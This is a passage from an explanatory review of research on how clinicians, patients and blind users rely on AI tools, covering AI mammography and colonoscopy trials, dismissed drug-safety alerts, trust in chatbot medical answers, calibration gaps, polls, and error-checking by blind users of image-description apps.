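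Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found within two years otherwise. Some would have caused harm later, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused any. The position paper takes the more optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. ecancer also reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years.

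### Misleading on some cases, better overall

MASAI's good results do not show that its radiologists resisted the AI's errors. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers that an AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked alone. The same thing could have happened in MASAI without making the overall result worse. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses the other 10:

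| | Number of cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marks | 90 | 67 | 80 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 84 |

Readers with the AI find 13 more of the marked cancers and three fewer of the unmarked ones. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would have to miss about a third of all cancers before readers did better without it. Taib and colleagues' experiment concerns the second row of this table, while MASAI measured only the total. A hospital that wants to find as many cancers as possible should use this AI, even though three women in the example would have been diagnosed earlier without it. The hospital should also find out whether the AI tends to miss a particular type of cancer, because the same group of patients would then repeatedly be diagnosed later.

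The MASAI trial does not show why its AI succeeded where computer-aided detection had disappointed. Modern systems are more accurate, and MASAI also used the AI's risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The trial tested this sorting together with the AI's marks on the images, so it can't separate their benefits.

A different arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had thought them normal. The AI could therefore draw attention to a cancer they had missed, without a low score leading them to overlook one. This combination also did better than conventional reading. However, it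 still needs two radiologists for every mammogram, so it gives up most of the labour saving that MASAI achieved.

### When the AI is switched off

Clinicians who get used to a tool may also do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen during the procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

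Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before AI arrived at four Polish centres with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The centres had joined a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

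Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking experiment that suggests how this could happen. People's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI was marking growths. Doctors who kept that habit when working without AI might miss growths they would once have found. This could be a lasting effect of having relied on AI output, but it would not be automation bias in the strict sense, because there would be no output to follow.

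Several other explanations are possible. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. However, they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and such patients may have differed in their risk. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

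The doctors may have been busier after the AI arrived, and if they hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas whether or not the AI had changed their habits. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, although these were rare in both periods.

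A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
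|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller fall remains possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors might lose skill while they use AI and regain it after they stop. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they had never relied on it much, using it would have done little to weaken their skills. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the "before" and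 "after" phases, so improvement from practice could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues has the same weakness. Detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. So far, nobody has replicated the Polish study's worrying result.

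The warning still matters for how researchers interpret other trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate the AI's benefit, because its control group will do unusually badly. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou replies that researchers would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

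### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians ignore some automated outputs most of the time. Prescribing programs, for example, warn doctors when a new drug might interact with another or the patient may be allergic to it. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care and found that prescribers had overridden 53% of them. They reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged only about half appropriate. If their judgments were right, the rest were cases of under-reliance.

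Frequent false alarms are an obvious reason for this behaviour. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It generated alerts for 18% of hospital patients, only 12% of whom had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. A doctor who expects such an alert to be wrong is usually right, and she may have dozens of others to deal with. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, also reports that frequent false alarms and badly integrated software added to clinicians' work and disrupted it.

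Clinicians dismiss many alerts, yet they follow wrong suggestions in experiments. One explanation is that people learn how useful a tool generally is and then treat all its outputs in much the same way. Radiologists confirmed most of the pulmonary embolism flags and came to reject fewer of them. Prescribers saw mostly unhelpful warnings and learned to click past them. Either habit works well on average but fails when a usually reliable program is wrong or a usually unreliable one is right.

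The records may also make dismissal look more common, relative to omission, than it is. Software logs every alert that a doctor overrides, but it can't log a dangerous drug combination that she missed because no alert appeared.

### What the pooled trials add

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 12,657 participants, almost all of them patients. AI support improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.36). This effect is small by the usual convention and was only just statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers left out the trial with the largest effect. They also estimated that the true effect in new settings could plausibly be between −0.24 and 0.60, so AI could make clinicians less accurate in some of them.

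Even this modest result may be unreliable. In the text, the largest trial is a study of chest X-rays, but in the reference list it is a study of bleeding in the brain. The averages also look inconsistent. Four of the trials have a combined effect of 0.38, and adding a fifth with only 58 doctors and almost no effect should not halve that figure. The analysis also omitted MASAI, which had more than eight times as many participants as the five trials combined.

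Counting favourable studies makes the results look much better. Strong and colleagues classed the findings of 121 of their 140 studies, or 86%, as positive, though a study could count as positive because clinicians liked the software. They warn against treating the figure as an estimate of how well AI works, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings, and few tracked patient outcomes.

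Neither review can show how often clinicians deferred to wrong outputs, because an average effect combines cases where the AI helped with cases where it misled them.

### A live test with thyroid patients

Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, recorded decisions before and after AI advice in examinations of real patients. Twenty medical students and doctors scanned five volunteers who had lumps in the thyroid gland. Each examiner rated how suspicious a lump looked on ultrasound, then chose an image for an AI called S-Detect, which classified the lump as possibly benign or possibly malignant. The examiner then rated the lump again. The researchers used the ratings and the size of the lump to work out whether the examiner was in effect recommending a biopsy.

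The AI made no difference overall. Participants' recommendations matched those of three experts about 70% of the time before participants saw the AI's answer and about 69% afterwards. Participants changed their recommendations in 11 of about 90 cases, from wrong to right in four and from right to wrong in seven. The changes from right to wrong make up about 8% of cases, which is similar to the rates in Goddard's review, but the numbers are so small that the excess of harmful changes could be due to chance. Students made seven of the 11 changes, and the most experienced group made one.

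Some of the harmful changes may have followed correct answers from the AI, because S-Detect predicted whether a lump was cancer, while the participants had to judge whether it was suspicious enough to biopsy. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, but only one had cancer. For the other three, "possibly benign" was the right diagnosis, but it could have persuaded a participant to lower the rating and drop a biopsy that the experts thought necessary.

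The AI's accuracy also depended on who was holding the probe, ranging from 40% to 100% across participants, although they all scanned the same five people. On the one cancer, S-Detect was right only 15% of the time. In most reader studies, everyone gets the same carefully chosen images, so this problem doesn't arise. In a clinic, someone who takes a poor image may misjudge the lump and lead the AI to misjudge it too, and the AI's agreement will then be falsely reassuring.

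Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that five patients are far too few to show how S-Detect would perform in general. They recommend that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The pulmonary embolism study had AI results and final diagnoses for more than 50,000 scans, but it could not show how many radiologists had changed their minds because it lacked their first decisions.

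## How accurate people believe medical AI to be

To measure over-trust, researchers need to know how accurate a tool is and how accurate people believe it is, but few studies record both. The pulmonary embolism records, for example, don't show how accurate the radiologists thought the AI was. Opinion polls record beliefs about AI but don't test the advice people received. Experiments can record both if researchers check the quality of the answers before people judge them.

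### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply. GPT-3, an early language model, answered the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". 56% of the answers met this standard, and the rest counted as low accuracy.

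In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer apiece. The answers came from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants imagined that they were the patient and did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
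| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers scored only slightly higher than the doctors', and the difference could easily be chance. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), a news report on the study's publication in *NEJM AI*, therefore goes too far in saying that participants preferred the AI even when it was wrong. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

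People called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which is still worrying. But "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong, since the group included any answer that all four physicians marked "maybe". The physicians also knew they were rating an AI. When Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to rate answers without knowing the source, those physicians rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their ratings, and the public less mistaken about them.

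Participants found the AI's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. Some doctors had evidently typed in a hurry, leaving misspellings and unexplained abbreviations. People who can't assess medical advice may rely on how well it is written, which would favour a language model even when its advice is poor.

In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but they rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

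### The calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure its confidence by comparing the probabilities it assigns to answers A, B, C and D. Users normally see only the written answer.

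Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table divides its answers in half by the model's confidence, and then divides the same answers in half by the readers' confidence.

| | Confidence | Answers right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 50 more confident answers | 90% | 44 (88%) | 2 points |
| Model, 50 less confident answers | 50% | 26 (52%) | 2 points |
| Readers, 50 more confident ratings | 95% | 36 (72%) | 23 points |
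| Readers, 50 less confident ratings | 75% | 34 (68%) | 7 points |

The readers' average confidence is 85% and the model's is 70%, so the calibration gap is 15 points. But averages can hide errors that cancel out, as when someone is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others. Steyvers and colleagues therefore compared readers and models by their expected calibration error, which averages the size of the errors in each group:

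expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |confidence − share right|)

For the model this is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, and for the readers it is 0.5 × 23 + 0.5 × 7 = 15 points. By this measure, the gap is 13 points.

The readers in this example can also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The answers they were surer of were right 72% of the time, and the others 68%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar weakness in real readers by comparing confidence within pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The models were more confident in the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so in only about 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

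In a second set of experiments, long explanations made readers more confident than short ones did, but readers of the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers who saw a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones to between 24 and 34.

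Readers were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure," and the calibration gap shrank considerably when the wording matched the model's confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues used exam and trivia questions, mostly outside medicine, answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Someone who knew how well these models usually performed would have seemed to overestimate them on these questions, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much people over-trust the models in everyday use.

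Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Even if a chatbot reported its confidence faithfully and left no calibration gap, people would therefore still trust its answers somewhat too much, especially in difficult cases.

### Spoken advice that agrees or disagrees

People often consult a chatbot with a diagnosis already in mind. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose eight written cases each, choosing from three options and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The researchers set the recommendation to agree with the participant in four cases and disagree in the other four.

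Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09 on average. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

However, an unbiased person could show much the same pattern. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of picking the right diagnosis and the AI has a 70% chance, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If the two agree, the person's confidence in the diagnosis should rise from 60% to about 88%. If they disagree, the person should switch to the AI's diagnosis, with confidence falling only to about 54%.

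Participants who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed provide better evidence of confirmation bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than confidence rose when the AI agreed. But these participants may have had the lowest opinion of the AI, and so had less reason to change their minds.

The experiment's sample was young and came largely from the researchers' own networks. The experiment also did not measure how often the AI led people to abandon a correct diagnosis, because the researchers, who were not doctors, did not score any option as correct. But the AI agreed with half of the participants' diagnoses whether or not they were right, so it presumably made some people more confident in wrong ones. Outside an experiment, that confidence might lead someone not to see a doctor.

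Participants heard half of the recommendations in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. They rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy but were not significantly more likely to follow its recommendations. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in how often they changed their diagnosis.

### What the public tells pollsters

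KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Estimates of how many users trust health advice from AI range from under a fifth to over two-thirds, largely because pollsters ask different questions. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025. Of those who ever got health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate and another 58% called it somewhat accurate. The share who believe it is accurate is therefore either 18% or 76%, depending on whether "somewhat accurate" counts. Among people who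 got information from health care providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate.

Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which 33% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. The question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, asked how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of the information and offered a neutral answer. KFF asked how much people trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information, and counted "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as trust. By that measure, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted the tools.

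None of these answers can be compared directly with a chatbot's accuracy. Someone who calls chatbots "somewhat accurate" might mean they are right 60% of the time or 90%. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all users find the information helpful. But people can find wrong information helpful if they don't know it is wrong.

Trust is much higher among people who use AI more. In the Pew survey, 45% of frequent users rated the information as highly accurate, compared with 13% of other users. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who trust AI may use it more, or using it may build trust, either because it deserves trust or because users don't notice its mistakes.

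There is less evidence on how often people check what a chatbot tells them. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, but many may have gone for treatment rather than to check the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked more directly in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, but only 63 of their 297 participants had used chatbots for health. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

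According to its published questionnaire, KFF's May poll asked about checking health information from social media but not from AI. KFF's summary nonetheless suggests that few users of either verify health information. For AI, the poll asked how confident people were that they could tell true health information from false. Among all adults, 56% were at least somewhat confident, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Their confidence could be misplaced, as it was when people in Shekar's experiment guessed who had written an answer.

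### What clinicians report

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians and found that 72% use AI in their practices. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share at 81%, a figure that also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

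Physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. About three-quarters thought that AI improved their ability to care for patients, but a physician could think this and still believe that its diagnoses are often wrong.

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of clinicians verify AI outputs, mostly by consulting trusted databases or clicking on citations. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in this result because it sells UpToDate, one of the databases the report names. In the same survey, 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting another source.

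The 77% figure also doesn't show how often clinicians check. NBC interviewed doctors who use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that cites medical sources, and Gizmodo reports that most said they clicked on the sources only when an answer was unexpected. That saves time and should catch some glaring errors, but a doctor who works this way will rarely check a wrong answer that matches her mistaken first impression.

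### Why wary people still follow advice

People can follow a tool they doubt if they think it is more reliable than their own guess. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about a symptom and their own guess a 40% chance. They might tell a pollster that they neither trust nor distrust AI, but without other information, they should follow the chatbot whenever it disagrees with their guess. An experimenter would then see complete compliance from someone with a low opinion of the tool.

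Steyvers and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's answer in view. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped people tell which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers to replace them with, and their accuracy did not improve.

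Practical obstacles can also make people follow advice they doubt. In Gallup's poll, 14% of recent users said they turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they could not access a provider. Checking the advice with a doctor might be too expensive or impossible for them. In an experiment, following advice costs nothing, and participants usually have nobody else to ask.

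General questions about AI also don't measure how people judge a particular answer. Someone may distrust chatbots in general but feel able to spot their mistakes, and so accept every answer that looks reasonable. Polls of the whole public also include many people who never use AI for health because they distrust it, whereas experimenters show the advice to every participant.

Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict deference among the physicians Vinas and colleagues studied, though they did in the annotation experiment described earlier. Stated trust may therefore partly indicate who is more likely to defer, but it is a poor predictor of how often people defer.

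Gallup's poll shows how easily the two can be confused. It found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI advice, although only 4% strongly trusted such advice. Raynes and Maese suggest that many people are making decisions without full confidence in the information. That is probably true, but a third of recent users trusted it at least somewhat, and everyone who skipped a visit could have come from that group. Their estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit looks too high. If a quarter of US adults have used AI for health, 14% of them would be about 9 million. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who skipped a visit how likely they thought the advice was to be right, and what they would have done without it.

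## Blind people and AI descriptions they cannot check by sight

A blind user may doubt an app's answer but be unable to check it by sight. Researchers have therefore studied how often blind people notice errors in AI descriptions and what they do when a description seems wrong.

### How a photograph becomes speech

The user photographs something with a phone and hears a description. Smart glasses have a camera in the frame, which leaves the hands free but requires the user to aim with the head. Older apps use separate programs to read text, look up barcodes or choose a label for an object from a fixed list. Newer ones, such as Be My AI, send the photograph to a multimodal language model. The model converts the image into numbers, combines them with the user's question, and generates a reply piece by piece, favouring words that are likely given the image and the reply so far. The user can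 then ask follow-up questions.

Problems can start with the photo, because a blind user can't see whether the label is in the frame or whether the picture is blurry or too dark. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people tried Be My AI in a laboratory and then used it for ten days in daily life. The app gave them little or no help with aiming the camera. Repeated attempts to get a usable picture were one reason some conversations were long, with the longest reaching 21 turns. Microsoft's Seeing AI announces which edges of a page are in view, but users told Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (*Misfitting With AI*, 2024) that they still had to work out which way to move the phone and how far.

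Small or curved text causes further errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test of two older reading tools, which recognised every word on flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Layout can also cause problems. One of the 26 people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed heard "10/01" in a work document as 1 October, when it meant 10 January. Another tried to follow a recipe on a brownie mix box while the app jumped between the instructions and the nutrition facts.

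A language model can also fill gaps in an image with guesses. One of Alharbi's participants tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell. Older text readers also made many mistakes, but listeners could hear many of them, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" or "Heetos" for "Cheetos", and regular users corrected these in their heads. A language model's mistakes are more likely to be real brands and plausible numbers, so a listener is less likely to notice them.

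### Explaining away a strange caption

Evidence of over-trust in these tools predates today's language models. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with computer-generated captions of their pictures. Four captions were completely wrong and four others left out something important. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" showed how confident the program was.

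Hillary Clinton tweeted that some people "may say our best days are behind us". The caption, which began with a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder were an old man. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, and its caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the person pictured might be a gay tennis player. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with an arm around the other.

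The text of each tweet was evidence against its caption, and these participants explained that evidence away, which is automation bias in the strict sense. But some participants also underestimated how badly the program could fail. One said that if the racquet was a mistake, the object might be a beach ball or a badminton racquet. Someone who expects only small errors like these has good reason to look for a connection with sport.

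People's accounts of their habits were a poor guide to their behaviour. The woman who suggested the elderly skateboarder said she only half trusted the captions and never shared a picture without checking it with her daughter, who had grown tired of the requests. Yet she admitted she would probably have shared this one as a photograph of a skateboarder.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to test whether wording could make people more sceptical. Everyone received the same ten tweets and captions. Some participants received the program's confidence in a positive form, such as "There's a 10% chance that's a person holding a tennis racquet". Others received it in a negative form, such as a 90% chance that the caption was wrong. Each form had a version in numbers and a version in words.

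With the negative wording, people trusted captions that fitted their tweets badly slightly less (1.8 rather than 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 rather than 3.8 out of 5). They found captions that fitted well slightly more helpful with this wording (4.0 rather than 3.8). These differences are small, and the experiment did not measure what people would do with a caption. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the wordings.

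The verbal versions differed in strength as well as framing, since "I have absolutely no idea" is a much stronger warning than "I'm only sort of confident". However, numbers and words gave similar results, so the difference in strength is probably not the whole explanation.

A warning can also mislead if the confidence figure it uses is wrong. One picture of an alligator on a golf course was captioned as a horse in a green field, with 98% confidence. Participants given the negative wording were told that the chance of error was only 2%. A caption could also mislead because it fit the tweet. For example, a caption about a swimming bear suited a tweet about wildlife photographs, but the animals were otters.

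### Wrong labels on groceries

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors people catch when they are looking for them. They sent 15 groceries to the homes of 12 blind people, four of whom were legally blind with some remaining sight. Participants heard the list of products, then photographed each one in two separate rounds, using a phone app the researchers had trained to recognise those products. Each time, they judged whether the app's label was right and rated their certainty. The app was right 76% of the time.

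| Participant's judgement | App's label | Average number per participant | Certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Right | 21.8 | 90% |
| Accepted | Wrong | 3.7 | 84% |
| Rejected | Wrong | 3.2 | 76% |
| Rejected | Right | 0.8 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong labels, and they did no better in the second round (46%) than in the first (51%). They were almost as sure of the wrong labels they accepted as of the right ones, so their confidence barely helped them tell the two apart. Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

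Checking helped. About 86% of the labels that participants accepted were correct, roughly ten percentage points higher than for the app alone, and they rejected very few correct labels. Individual results varied so widely that the true average share of errors caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Touch helped people catch the app's errors only when the products it confused felt different. A carton of chicken broth sounds and feels more liquid than diced tomatoes, but cans of the same drink in different flavours feel the same. One participant discovered that the app had misidentified a can only because it called both cans apricot, when one had to be mango.

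These similar products made the task harder than much everyday use. In other ways it was easier, because participants knew that errors were likely, had heard all the possible answers, and could give each label their full attention. The app also gave short labels, whereas a long description from a language model contains many more details that could be wrong.

### Two weeks of questions to GPT-4o

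Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study is the most detailed record of how blind people use a language model in daily life. Between October and December 2024, 20 people used VisionPal, an app that the researchers built on GPT-4o to resemble commercial tools. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Over two weeks, participants made 551 entries. They asked about hotel doors, restaurant menus and the ripeness of pomegranates. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill.

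The researchers compared the app's opening descriptions with the photographs and found no invented details in 92% of them. The app did much worse on follow-up questions, even though the table leaves out questions that nobody could have answered from the photograph.

| App's response | All questions (549) | Questions about text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but not false | 63% | 41% |
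| Wrong or partly wrong | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined to answer | 11% | 18% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4% | 6% |

These percentages include questions that the app did not answer. Of the answers it gave, 26% contained false information. The share was 46% for answers about text and graphics, which is high for an app that people use to read labels. The false details were hard to notice and included wrong addresses and cooking times, as well as the wrong medication doses described earlier. About a third of the app's answers about where things were also contained errors.

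Participants rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". Comparing this rating with the error rate isn't enough to show over-trust, because each rating covered a whole entry, including the description, and people asked no questions in about a third of entries. Like answers to the pollsters' questions, the ratings also don't correspond to any particular error rate.

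Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of 446 rated entries, although 122 answers were wrong or partly wrong. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some entries contained several answers and others had no rating. Low ratings typically followed errors that participants learned of immediately. One man asked whether a cheese had any blue mould on it. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. If he had been alone, he would have had no reason to give a low rating.

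The team's earlier diary study suggests that trust depends partly on quality. Its participants used an app with an older captioning model, and only 32% of the 316 descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. Trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with the equivalent of 3.07 for VisionPal. Users could evidently tell, at least in general, that the older app was poor. The two studies scored accuracy differently, so they can't show whether trust rose by the right amount. But VisionPal's excellent descriptions may have led users to trust its reading of small print more than they should have.

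### How people check

Many blind people check the descriptions they hear. Alharbi's participants, who all used visual assistance tools at least weekly, described many ways of doing this. One shook cans to tell beans from corn. Another, whose app suggested that a package might contain ice pops, could feel through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. A third asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, dialled it, and reached the school counsellor instead. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an app asked about ripe fruit should tell the user to check its smell and softness.

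Participants also compared apps, but this sometimes showed only that something was wrong. When one app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, the user knew that at least one was wrong but not what the object was. Others asked sighted people, casually for small things, such as a driver for the colour of a shirt, and more deliberately when accuracy or privacy was important.

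For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people about how they checked an app's answers. One took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the app if its answers agreed. Another scanned a product's barcode and checked that the app's description matched it.

The barcode is usually the better check, because it identifies the product from a database and doesn't depend on how a model interprets a picture. Several photographs can all mislead a model in the same way. Suppose an app is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will give three wrong answers in a row only once in 1,000 attempts. If the errors have a lasting cause, such as a shiny label or a product that the model doesn't know, it could do so almost once in ten. Two apps that use the same model may share its mistakes too. (Researchers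 have also tested showing several models' answers together, which saves the user from switching between apps.)

People are also more careful when an error would be serious. One of Sakib's participants double-checked medicines but didn't care whether a can contained Coke or Pepsi. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 people, who preferred to ask a human about medical and financial matters and about important directions. (Sakib's six participants may be among these 19, because the teams overlap and recruited people in the same way.)

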